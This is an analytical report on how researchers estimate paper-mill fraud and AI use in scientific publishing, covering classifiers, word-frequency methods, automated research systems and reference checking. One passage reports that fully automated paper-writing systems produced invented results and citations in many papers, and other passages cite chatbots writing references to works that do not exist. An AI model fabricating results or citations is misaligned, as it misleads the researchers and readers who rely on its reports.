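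*PLOS ONE*'s head of publication ethics told Retraction Watch, in *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’*, that the problem affects the whole industry and that the journal was studied partly because it publishes its editors' names. The data support this, as the same test flagged 53 editors for retractions across ten journals from the publisher Hindawi, and also flagged 84 conferences run under the name of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). A journal that keeps its editors' records private could run the test itself and start by investigating the editors it flags, though about 70% of *PLOS ONE*'s retracted papers were handled by editors the test did not flag.

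### Batches of papers with shared images

Richardson and colleagues also used PubPeer comments to link papers that shared images. Two papers that present the same photograph as the result of different experiments can't both be accurate. They found 2,213 papers joined by 4,188 such links, in 20 separate clusters, the largest with 622 papers. Within the clusters, tightly linked groups of papers came mostly from the same few years and publishers, far more than chance would explain. This fits a paper mill that draws on a bank of images and places its papers in batches. By the time of the study, journals had retracted 34.1% of the papers.

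The network doesn't show what share of the whole literature is fabricated, because the researchers left out clusters of fewer than 30 papers and volunteers on PubPeer look hardest where they already expect trouble. An older study, which Richardson and colleagues cite, comes closer because it examined more than 20,000 articles from 1995 to 2014. It found inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8% of them, and at least half of those cases suggested deliberate manipulation. But that figure includes papers by scientists who doctored their own results, and it leaves out fabricated papers without images.

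### Whether fraud will overtake honest science

To measure how fast paper-mill output is growing, Richardson and colleagues combined experts' lists into one of 32,786 suspected paper-mill papers. The yearly number of suspected papers doubled every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retracted papers, 3.6 years for papers with PubPeer comments and 15 years for the whole literature. The researchers extended these trends to 2030 and concluded that fraud is growing far faster than legitimate science.

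The projection stops at 2030, and continuing it shows how little weight it can bear. If suspected papers double every 1.5 years and all papers every 15, the suspected share doubles every

1 ÷ (1/1.5 − 1/15) ≈ 1.67 years

Suppose that 10,000 of the 5.6 million articles published in 2020 were suspect, or about 0.2%. If the trend continued, about a million of the 8.9 million papers published in 2030 would be suspect, or 11%. Suspected papers would make up half of the literature around 2034, and by 2036 they would outnumber all papers published, which is impossible. The growth must therefore slow, but the trend can't be used to predict when. Customers, willing journals and money are all limited, and a publication that anyone can buy is worth less on a CV.

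The starting figures are also doubtful, because they count only detected papers. If investigators caught 1% of mill papers at first and 10% a few years later, the count would grow tenfold with no change in fraud. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this, and allow that large-scale fraud may always have existed unnoticed. Retraction counts have the same weakness. In *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (Daily Baltic, 2026), a researcher who studies retractions said that journals now retract about two papers per 1,000 each year, and called this a measure of "cleanup".

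Scancar and colleagues measured growth differently, by applying one text classifier to 26 years of cancer papers. The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to just over 15% in the early 2020s, doubling roughly every five years. It levelled off after 2022, perhaps because publishers acted against mills, because mills changed their templates once AI writing tools arrived, or because PubMed, the biomedical database they used, was slow to list recent papers. The classifier learned mostly from papers published after 2013 and could have missed older templates, so even this slower growth may be exaggerated. Mill output has probably grown faster than science as a whole, but the evidence doesn't support a forecast that it will become the majority of papers.

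### A classifier for cancer papers

The cancer study is the largest attempt so far to estimate what share of one field's papers is fabricated. Scancar and colleagues took 2,202 retracted papers that the Retraction Watch database attributes to paper mills, and 2,202 control papers that they presumed genuine. They trained BERT, a language model that can classify text, on 70% of these papers, tuned it on 17.5%, and tested it on the rest. They gave the model only titles and abstracts. It assigned each sentence a probability of coming from a paper-mill paper, and they used the average across all sentences to decide whether to flag the paper.

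On the 551 test papers, its accuracy was 0.91. It flagged 239 of the 276 mill papers (a sensitivity of 0.87) and left 263 of the 275 genuine papers unflagged (a specificity of 0.96). In an external test on 3,094 papers that image experts had listed as suspect and 3,100 new controls, sensitivity was again 0.87 and specificity was 0.99.

The researchers also tried the model on 873 cancer papers in which others had found misidentified cell lines or wrong genetic sequences. These errors are common in mill papers but also occur in honest ones. The model flagged 72% of the papers without any information about the errors, so it seems to detect something more general than the wording of one batch of retractions.

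Scancar and colleagues then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. The model flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share was 22% for stomach cancer, 20% for liver cancer and under 2% for epidemiology. It passed 10% in 2022 in the tenth of journals with the highest impact factors, so avoiding low-ranked journals offers limited protection.

### Correcting the flagged share for classifier error

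The 9.87% includes honest papers that the model flagged by mistake and leaves out mill papers that it missed. If p is the true share of mill papers, the flagged share is

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the mill papers that the model catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

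With a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.96, the estimated share of mill papers is p = (0.0987 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.87 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.0587 ÷ 0.83, or about 7%. With a specificity of 0.90, the numerator becomes −0.0013, and the estimate is zero because a share can't be negative. At that specificity, the model wrongly flags one honest paper in ten, so it would flag about 10% of a literature with no mill papers, slightly more than the 9.87% flagged here.

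The unrounded counts from the two tests give these estimates:

| Test papers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share | Flagged papers that are from mills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (551) | 0.866 | 0.956 | 6.7% | 59% |
| External (6,194) | 0.872 | 0.991 | 10.4% | 92% |
| Both combined | 0.872 | 0.988 | 10.1% | 89% |

The corrected share can be higher than the flagged share when the mill papers the model misses outnumber the honest papers it flags, as in the last two rows.

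Scancar and colleagues give a narrow range for the flagged share, 9.83% to 9.90%, but it covers only chance variation in a sample of 2.6 million papers, not uncertainty about the classifier. In the internal test, the classifier wrongly flagged 12 of 275 controls. That result is compatible with a false alarm rate of about 2.5% to 7.5%, which would put the true share anywhere from about 9% down to 3%.

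The same arithmetic applies to individual papers. Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 70% of flagged papers would be from mills, assuming a true share of 10% and the internal error rates. But under those assumptions, the model would have flagged about 12% of papers, more than it did. If the internal error rates are right, closer to 60% of flagged papers are from mills, and about 100,000 are honest. An editor who rejected papers on a flag alone would treat many authors unfairly. Three journals now use the model on submissions, and their staff do further checks before making any decision.

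### Whether the error rates apply to other papers

The correction works only if the model makes mistakes at the same rate on ordinary papers as on the test papers, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. To avoid including mill papers, Scancar and colleagues picked their controls from papers in four elite journals, papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and the most cited Taiwanese papers. A modest but genuine study of one gene in liver cancer from a provincial hospital probably looks more like a mill paper than any of these do. The model's true specificity may therefore be lower than either test suggests.

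The false alarm rate was 4.4% in the internal test, where more than a quarter of the controls were Taiwanese, and 0.9% in the external test, where the controls came from the Nordic countries and the elite journals. The different mix of controls may explain the gap, but there were too few false alarms to be sure.

As long as the model flags mill papers more readily than honest ones, its false alarm rate in any group of papers also can't be higher than the share it flags there. It flagged 2% of American cancer papers, so it wrongly flagged at most about 2% of the honest ones among them. Across the whole collection the limit is 9.87%, so a specificity of 0.90 is slightly too low to fit the data. An estimate of zero mill papers would require every flag to be wrong.

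For Chinese papers, the limit is too loose to be of much use. The model flagged 36% of them, and they make up 68% of all flagged papers. If it wrongly flags 10% of genuine Chinese papers, the corrected share for China is about 33%, but if it wrongly flags 30%, the share drops to 10%. Nobody has measured the actual rate of wrong flags for these papers. The controls included only 101 papers from Chinese institutions, all from the elite journals, and about 13 would have ended up in the internal test.

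The mill papers that the model missed are weak evidence that it isn't simply reacting to a Chinese style of writing. Scancar and colleagues read them as a sign of this because 90% had first authors in China, compared with 47% of the validation papers. But half of the validation papers were controls, few of them Chinese. If the 47% covers both halves, roughly nine in ten of the mill papers were Chinese, so nine in ten of the missed ones should be too. The comparison doesn't measure how often the model flags honest Chinese papers.

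Sensitivity may not carry over either, because the model was trained on papers from mills that journals had already caught and could miss more papers from mills that use other templates. Missed papers would make the true share higher than the estimate, while false positives would make it lower.

The best remedy is to check a random sample of papers from the field. Suppose experts examine 300 flagged and 300 unflagged papers without knowing which are which, and judge 180 of the flagged papers and 6 of the unflagged ones to be fabricated. The estimate is then 0.0987 × 60% + 0.9013 × 2%, or about 7.7%, and it doesn't depend on the original controls. The unflagged sample matters because 2% of such a large group adds almost two percentage points. The experts would need raw data or images for many of these papers, since relying on abstracts alone would lead them to repeat the model's mistakes.

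### Matching papers to advertisements

Mills often advertise a paper by title before it appears, so a more direct method is to look for advertised titles among published papers. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) collected advertisements for places on IEEE conference papers from more than 200 social media channels. They used software to find the same or nearly the same titles in the proceedings, and people checked the matches. Of 4,407 advertised titles, 2,062 matched papers in 366 proceedings. According to Berroir's interview, the team had expected about a hundred offers, half of them leading to a published paper. Abalkina had earlier used the method on a single mill's website in *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), and found that 419 of 1,009 offers led to published papers.

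A match of this kind is much stronger evidence than a similar writing style, because somebody offered that particular paper for sale. It doesn't show which of the authors paid or whether the results are false, and a short generic title could match by accident. The publisher has since accepted most of the evidence. It had retracted only 66 of the papers by August 2026 (李 2026, *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发*). By early November it had retracted 1,622, or 79%, after withdrawing 1,417 at once with notices that they may have been sold (王 2026, *创纪录的撤稿*). The publisher's review started from the outside investigation, so it isn't a fully independent check.

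The 2,062 papers are a minimum because the method misses many sales. Sellers delete many advertisements within weeks or months, some sales happen in private, and an author can change a title before publication. IEEE conferences publish about 350,000 papers a year, so the matches amount to about 0.1% of six years' output. IEEE gives a figure of less than 0.06% for the papers in the mass retraction, according to Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review*.

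The low average obscures how concentrated the papers were in certain conferences. In one conference, 23.5% of the papers matched an advertisement, and the share was above 10% in every conference with at least 25 matches. At some IEEE conferences, up to 73% of papers had exactly six authors. Abalkina suspects this is because customers don't want to pay for a seventh author position that a web page might not display. Honest teams of six are common, so the number of authors can't show that a particular paper was sold, but an organiser could use such a pattern to decide which conference to audit first.

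### Screening for tortured phrases

Some authors hide plagiarism by running copied text through software that replaces words with synonyms, even in fixed technical terms. Researchers call the resulting terms tortured phrases. Retraction Watch's *plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023) gives the examples "bosom peril" for "breast cancer" and "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". In October 2026 IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers that contained tortured phrases, including one that mentioned "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026).

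The Problematic Paper Screener, developed by Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues, searches the literature for known tortured phrases. According to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025), it had a list of 6,545 phrases and had found them in 18,582 documents. A person checks each result, because some papers quote the phrases for good reasons. For example, *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an article about tortured phrases in data visualisation research, predicts that the screener will flag it.

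Few false alarms should remain after that check, since hardly any honest author would write "counterfeit consciousness", even in a second language. The phrases still prove only that somebody disguised a text, and that person may have been a lone plagiarist with no connection to a mill.

Missed papers are the larger problem, because the screener can find only phrases that somebody has already noticed. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) gives a rare measure of this. It examined 101 papers on predicting software faults and found tortured phrases in two, which implies a share of between 0.2% and 7%. Running the screener on all 7,375 papers from the initial search turned up only nine more. At a rate of two in 101, the larger set would contain about 146 affected papers, and even at 0.2% it would contain about 15. The screener therefore probably missed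 most of them, although the 101 papers had been through a selection and may not have been typical.

The list's coverage is even thinner outside science and engineering, with only 42 phrases from the humanities and social sciences. Language models can also reword a text fluently, so the absence of tortured phrases is only weak evidence that a recent paper is genuine. The screener works best for finding individual papers to investigate, and its totals shouldn't serve as estimates of how much is fabricated.

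### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the variation in published figures comes from counting different things. The estimate of about 2% comes from a 2023 Nature report that 1.5% to 2% of all papers published in 2022, and about 3% of those in biology and medicine, closely resembled known paper-mill products. The 9.87% figure for cancer research is also based on resemblance, but with a different model, threshold and set of examples. A co-author of the IEEE study told INFO.zcu, in *Unscrupulous practices of paper mills*, that the share is above 20% in some specialised fields.

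Other figures measure submissions or people rather than published papers. Scancar and colleagues mention reports that between 2% and 46% of submissions to journals come from mills. Journals reject many of these, and a mill that sends one manuscript to five journals adds five to the count. In a survey of medical residents in southwest China, which Richardson and colleagues cite, 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let others write papers for them, or written papers for others. Many of them may have done so only once.

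Estimates of the share of mill papers that journals have acted on vary for the same reason. Abalkina and Kleiner's *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges* compares 56,000 retracted or corrected mill papers with an estimated total of 400,000, which gives 14%. Richardson and colleagues found that journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers in their own collection. Experts had already listed those papers, so editors were more likely to have heard about them.

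Part of the spread is real, however. Richardson and colleagues compared six neighbouring subfields of RNA biology, using corrections for ordinary errors to gauge how closely people recheck published work. The correction rate was similar in all six, at 1.5% to 2.5% of papers. The retraction rate was about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 but peaked at about 4% for long noncoding RNAs and for microRNAs in cancer. Differences in scrutiny are therefore unlikely to explain this 40-fold gap. Mills seem to prefer subjects in which one template fits hundreds of genes, the data are easy to invent and few people will repeat the experiment.

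The average share of fabricated papers across a field is a poor guide to the share in a narrow topic within it. If 2% of a field's papers are fabricated, a review of 20 randomly chosen papers has a 33% chance of including at least one. In a subfield where the share is 20%, a review of the same size has a 99% chance and will include four on average.

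## Judging what AI has changed in the production of papers

AI has made writing cheaper for paper mills, but also for honest authors, so a headline figure about AI in science may have little to do with fraud. News reports and studies use the phrase "AI-generated papers" for four different things:

| Kind of paper | What researchers count | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research with AI-polished prose | Shifts in word frequency, or passages that a detector flags | Whether the findings are true |
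| Formulaic papers built from open datasets | Papers that test one factor against one disease in the same public data | Whether anyone used AI, and whether a given finding is false |
| Plagiarised or fabricated papers | Copied text, reused images, authors who don't exist | Whether a person or a model produced the text |
| Sound research done largely by AI | Disclosures and logs of AI work, plus checks of the results | How many authors used AI without saying so |

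The meaning of a published figure depends on what the researchers counted and in what unit, since a share of sentences is not a share of papers. One paper can belong in several rows. Nonexistent references can appear in any row, so readers can't use them to tell which kind of paper they have.

### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, studied 1,121,912 preprints and journal papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They counted how often words appeared in papers from before ChatGPT and in text that a language model had produced, then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched each month's papers. For a single word, the relationship is

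observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

where α is the share of sentences that a model substantially modified. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in this month's papers. Then α = (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 25%. The real method combines many words.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures they had made themselves, and its errors stayed below 3.5 percentage points. For September 2024 they estimated α at 22.5% in computer science abstracts, 8.9% in the Nature group's journals and 7.7% in mathematics. The method also gave 2.4% for computer science in November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, when the true figure must have been close to zero. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written* (2026) corrects for such false positives with the formula used above for the cancer classifier. That formula would lower the 22.5%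 to about 21% if the method misses nothing.

The weak point is the AI frequency, which depends on the model and the prompts that researchers choose. Two studies of this type arrived at 18% and 35% for the same computer science abstracts, according to Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. Their own method needs no AI-written samples. They took 379 marker words that had become unusually common by 2024, and extended each word's 2018–2022 trend to predict how often people would have used it without AI. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, against a predicted 33%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, the assisted share must be at least

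(0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 25%

A group of marker words gives a higher minimum estimate of AI use than a single word, because an assisted paper is more likely to contain at least one of them. When nearly all assisted papers contain one, the minimum is close to the true share of assisted papers. Holzwarth and colleagues applied this method to 1.19 million open-access papers and estimated that authors had used AI in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by December 2025.

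The newest estimate for biomedicine, 89%, is easy to misread because it counts a paper if a model edited any part of it. In samples of 255 words, the share was 68% for discussion sections but only 32% for methods. It was much higher in countries where most people aren't native English speakers (72% in 2025, against 37% elsewhere), which is consistent with authors using AI to translate and polish their writing.

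The estimate also assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend. Some people may have picked up words from chatbots, and others now avoid words known as signs of AI writing. Bekkerman and colleagues found 71 words that surged after 2022 and then fell, including "delve", which peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. Tracking only that word would have suggested that AI use was declining.

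### Why word frequencies cannot convict a single paper

In the example with α at 25%, the word is five times as common in AI sentences as in human ones. People still wrote 750 of every 2,000 sentences that contain it, so an editor who treated the word as proof of AI use would be wrong 37.5% of the time. Such errors mostly cancel out in an estimate for a million papers, but not in a judgment about a single author.

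Human readers and older detectors are both poor at judging whether an individual text is AI-written. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which researchers missed a third of the medical abstracts written by ChatGPT and mistook 14% of the human-written ones for AI. In another study, detectors misclassified more than half of the samples by non-native English writers.

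Newer detectors are much more accurate. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had 15 models rewrite passages from older arXiv papers, then trained a detector on images of the human and AI versions. It caught 93% of the prose and 92% of the proofs written by the strongest models, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human passages. A leading commercial detector, using extracted text and its standard setting, caught 32% of the same kind of proofs. In arXiv's mathematics papers from August 2026, Huang and colleagues detected AI writing in 17.6% of proofs and 23.1% of prose passages, up from almost none before 2023.

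An error rate of 0.1% per passage is still too high for automatic rejection. If a human-written paper has 50 passages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Even if people had written all of them without AI, the detector would flag at least one passage in about 2,000. At a stricter setting, with an error rate of 0.01%, that number falls to about 200, and the detector still catches more than 82% of AI passages. These error rates come from passages written before ChatGPT, and could be higher for people whose style has changed since.

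Detectors also give much lower estimates than word counts do. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a classifier flagged 195 of 7,251 medical articles, or 2.7%. This is compatible with the 89%, because the articles go back to January 2022, before ChatGPT, and the classifier looked for generated text rather than any trace of AI editing. Only six of the 195 flagged articles disclosed AI use.

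### More papers, and a weaker signal of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues measured how authors' output changed after they began using AI. They treated each author as an adopter from the first preprint whose abstract their word-frequency detector flagged, then compared adopters with similar authors who had not adopted AI. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists. The increase reached almost 90% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably had the most to gain from help with English.

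The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. An author has to post a paper before the detector can flag it, so people in a productive spell are more likely to count as adopters. The data also end in June 2024, and arXiv submissions have doubled in the past two years, according to Gault (2026). Even if every arXiv author had started using AI in that time and gained 36%, submissions would have needed to grow by another 47% to double. More authors, stronger models or automated submissions could account for the rest.

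Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether sophisticated writing still indicates good research. They scored complexity by the length of sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among preprints written without AI, but a lower chance among those written with AI. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, showed the same reversal.

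Some papers may not have had time to reach a journal by June 2024, but that wouldn't explain the conference result. Editors should probably stop treating polished prose as evidence of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on famous names and universities instead, which would hurt the unknown authors whom AI has helped most.

### Formulaic papers from a health survey

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle. Its data are free, and ready-made software can download and analyse them. An author can pick one factor, such as vitamin D, and one condition, such as depression, and produce a publishable correlation within hours.

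*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers of this type from the past decade. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

Many of the findings may be false, even though the data are real. Twenty-eight of the papers each linked a factor to depression at the usual threshold of significance, with a few factors appearing more than once. When a factor has no link to depression, a test will still pass that threshold 5% of the time. The latest survey has more than 700 variables, so testing 700 unrelated to depression would produce about 35 apparent links. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 papers as one set of tests and applied a standard correction, only 13 findings remained significant. The other 15 could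 still be true. The correction may also be too mild, since nobody knows how many tests authors ran and didn't report.

Authors also chose which years to analyse. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the available data. Two of them linked the measure to diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although the survey had diabetes data for 1999–2020. Authors can justify leaving out some years if the survey changed how it measured something, but they should say so.

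*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 papers that tested the same combination of factor and condition as another paper. The yearly count rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, a 17-fold rise, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. If authors chose topics at random, doubling the number of papers would produce about four times as many matching pairs, so growth alone doesn't explain the rise.

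Neither study tested the papers for AI text. The link to AI rests on timing and on how easily a model could do the work, and some of the papers may be from teams that used only the free software. The difference matters little to an editor, who can ask in either case why the authors chose this factor and these years, how many others they tried, and whether someone has already published the result. The publisher Frontiers now requires new experiments or additional data for such manuscripts. It rejected more than 12,000 simple analyses of public data in a year, over 3,000 of them based on NHANES, according to *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026).

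### A network of fake preprints

A case from 2026 involved outright plagiarism. Elle O'Brien, a University of Michigan data scientist, was looking through new citations of her work on Google Scholar when she found a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with two colleagues. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reports that the copy's six listed authors did not exist, though three had the same university affiliations as the real authors. Many of the references had nothing to do with the subject, and the same few researchers kept appearing in them.

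One of O'Brien's co-authors then examined a conference paper by the researcher who seemed to benefit most. Of its 91 citations, 87 came from preprint servers, including 15 from fake papers on SSRN. He traced the originals that the fake papers had reworded by searching for distinctive terms that a language model would be unlikely to change. Any editor can quickly do the same. He also opened the arXiv papers that supposedly cited the work and couldn't find the citation in any of them, so those index entries were apparently wrong. Elsevier, which owns SSRN, has removed all 15 fake papers.

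The researcher denies involvement. He says he noticed abnormal citations in November 2025, closed his Google Scholar profile and asked the servers to remove the papers, and he suspects that someone impersonated him. A second researcher whose work the fakes cited also denied involvement and asked SSRN to take one down. Nobody has established who uploaded the papers, and the investigators point out that anyone could use the same method to frame a colleague. A list of beneficiaries is therefore only a starting point. Payment records or the accounts that submitted the papers would be stronger evidence.

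Shared mistakes can also suggest that papers have a common source. Rock-Torcivia reports that the forensic scientist James Heathers found the same few errors in about 200 medical papers, including "Kolmogorovor" for the mathematician Kolmogorov. Heathers suspects that a paper mill sold variants of one paper. Authors who copy from each other could also spread a rare error, but its recurrence across supposedly independent patient studies is much better evidence of a common source than a fluent, AI-like style.

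### Systems that write whole papers

Some systems now choose a question, run the experiments and write the paper without help. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two out of three average papers. People had also picked the three papers from a larger set. The team judged that none was good enough for the main conference.

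*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of typical output because it does not select the best papers. The system ran for 417 hours and wrote 166 papers on AI. Volunteer reviewers, who could inspect the code and logs, wrote 282 reviews of 140 of them. On a scale of 0 to 10, with 6 as the acceptance threshold, the mean rating was 3.17 and no reviewer gave more than 6. Two of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers averaged 6, as did 14 of the 45 with only one. Reviewers reported integrity problems, a category that includes invented results and citations, in 39 of the 140 papers.

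The reviewers rated presentation higher than soundness or contribution, and automated reviewers tend to do the same. In *ScientistOne* (2026), one such reviewer scored papers by a version of The AI Scientist at 3.1 out of 4 for clarity and 1.5 for soundness. No system in *MLReplicate* (2026) averaged more than 2 out of 4. But journals shouldn't rely on automated review to keep weak papers out. The reviewer that Yamada and colleagues built matched human decisions about as well as human reviewers match each other, but it would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected in 2025.

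Authors can also automate revision. The system in *AppliedScientist* (2026) takes a paper through five rounds of automated criticism, new experiments and rewriting. In four of its example papers, it fixed 21 of 28 weaknesses in execution but only one of six in the underlying idea. An automated system can add a missing experiment for a few dollars, so a missing experiment may soon be a poor reason to suspect a paper.

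Most of these results come from models that developers have since improved on, so they probably understate what AI can do now. AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, including the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question about polynomials.

### Correct papers for sale

A paper mill could exploit that ability without publishing anything false. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026), a mathematician's warning published in October, describes how a company could generate thousands of worthwhile questions, have AI attempt them all, and sell authorship of the few it solved. The company could also have a model translate each proof into a form that a computer can check, and discard the failures. The warning is about a possible future rather than a known business, but some of the experts Dolores-Cuenca consulted thought it plausible within a few years.

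The theorems in such papers would be true, and other mathematicians could safely build on them. The deception would be about who did the work, which matters for hiring, promotion and grants. An AI detector would be little use, because a buyer can rewrite the paper by hand. It would also flag honest mathematicians who let a model draft a proof and then checked it. A journal therefore has to judge separately whether the result is right, which a checked proof settles, and whether the authors earned the credit. To find out whether they did, an editor could ask for drafts or have them explain the argument, though Dolores-Cuenca warns that an honest author may explain it badly because of nerves or a language barrier.

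### What a paper costs before and after AI

The table gives a rough cost per manuscript. The "before" figures are assumptions, because there is no good record of what papers used to cost. They are based on a researcher costing $80,000 a year, including overheads, and a hired writer costing $100 a day.

| Manuscript | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded copy of a preprint | $300 (three days' writing) | $13 (30,000 tokens and an hour's work) |
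| Single-factor survey paper | $6,200 (four weeks' research) | $680 (two days' research and an automated revision) |
| Machine learning paper | $20,000 (three months' research) | $1,120 (fully automated) |

Tokens are the word fragments that models process and developers charge for. Tang and colleagues spent about $186,000 on 21.6 billion tokens and the computers for their experiments, or $8.60 per million tokens. At that rate, rewording a preprint costs about 26 cents. Their average of $1,120 per paper leaves out the cost of developing the system. The $65 for an automated revision is from *AppliedScientist*, and the working times in the survey row are guesses. None of the figures includes publication fees, which AI doesn't reduce.

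On these assumptions, AI cuts the cost of a manuscript by a factor of 9 to 23. The saving on good papers is less certain. If 11.4% of automated papers are acceptable, as the reviews of all 140 papers suggest, each acceptable one costs about $9,800. If the share is two in 95, each costs about $53,000. At $20,000 per paper and ICLR's 32% acceptance rate, human-written papers cost $62,500 per acceptance, or less if rejected papers are resubmitted elsewhere. The volunteers also used a gentler standard than ICLR, so automated research may not yet be cheaper when the paper has to be good. Someone who posts a reworded preprint only for its reference list gets the full saving, because the paper doesn't need to be good.

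## Checking that references are real

A preprint posted only for its reference list can be hard to recognise from its prose, but anyone can check whether the works it cites exist, because free databases cover most of the literature. But checking software makes many mistakes, and at least one alarming estimate of nonexistent references came almost entirely from such mistakes.

### Matching a reference to a real work

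The check begins with parsing, which means splitting the reference into authors, title, journal, year and identifiers. Software that reads PDFs often gets this wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) retracts a claim from its earlier version that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led nowhere. The software had joined DOIs to the text that followed them, so the links failed, and it had treated fragments of tables as citations. It had extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. Of the 939 citations it labelled as phantoms, 652 matched real works, and none proved to be fabricated. İlter then repeated the audit with the authors' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine were in papers that the first audit had failed to read.

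Publishers' records can be wrong too. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) examined 828 references in computing education papers where the listed authors seemed not to match the cited work. In 229 cases, the reference was correct in the printed paper and wrong only in the publisher's database. A checker should therefore look at the printed reference before contacting an author.

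The next step is to search for the title in several indexes, because none of them is complete. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) accept a match if the titles are more than 90% similar. Only 0.4% of the references in real papers had no such match, compared with half of those that language models wrote on request. The software should also distinguish a failed search from one that found nothing. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of chatbots' answers about orthodontics, counting failed searches as nonexistent references raised the measured rate of such references from 74.2% to 89.8%.

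Many of the references that remain are to blog posts, software or reports, which scholarly indexes don't cover. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no match for 4.9% of references in their first search. Removing non-academic items lowered this to 2.33%, and correcting badly parsed titles and searching again lowered it to 1.54%. About two thirds of the references that looked suspicious at first were therefore harmless, even before a last search in Google Scholar.

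A person then has to search for whatever is left. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how *Nature*'s news team did this. They opened the link or DOI, searched the web for the title, and then looked through the archives of the journal that supposedly published the work. If they couldn't check the archives, they left the case undecided. This is slow work. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 flagged references, of which 739 were invalid.

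The checker should compare all the details, because many fakes combine pieces of real publications. Nine of İlter's 13 fakes did this. Two gave the correct arXiv identifier of a real paper alongside invented authors and an altered title, so anyone who followed the link would have found a real paper on the right subject. Automatic comparison of author names caught only two of the nine.

Wrong details in a reference don't prove that the work is invented. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the titles and author names for 931 real papers and asked for full references. Only 50.9% of the entries were completely correct, rising to 78.3% after the models revised them using authoritative records. Developers have since released stronger models, but an author who copies a reference from a chatbot can still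 get wrong details for a real paper.

### What a flag is worth

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which had serious problems:

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
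| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Nearly a third of these references were bad, far more than in ordinary papers. If 300 of every 100,000 references don't exist, a tool with RefChecker's error rates would catch about 291 of them but also flag about 50,600 real works, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. Neatly formatted papers may cause fewer false alarms, but even if the tool flagged only 1% of real works, about three in four of its flags would still be wrong.

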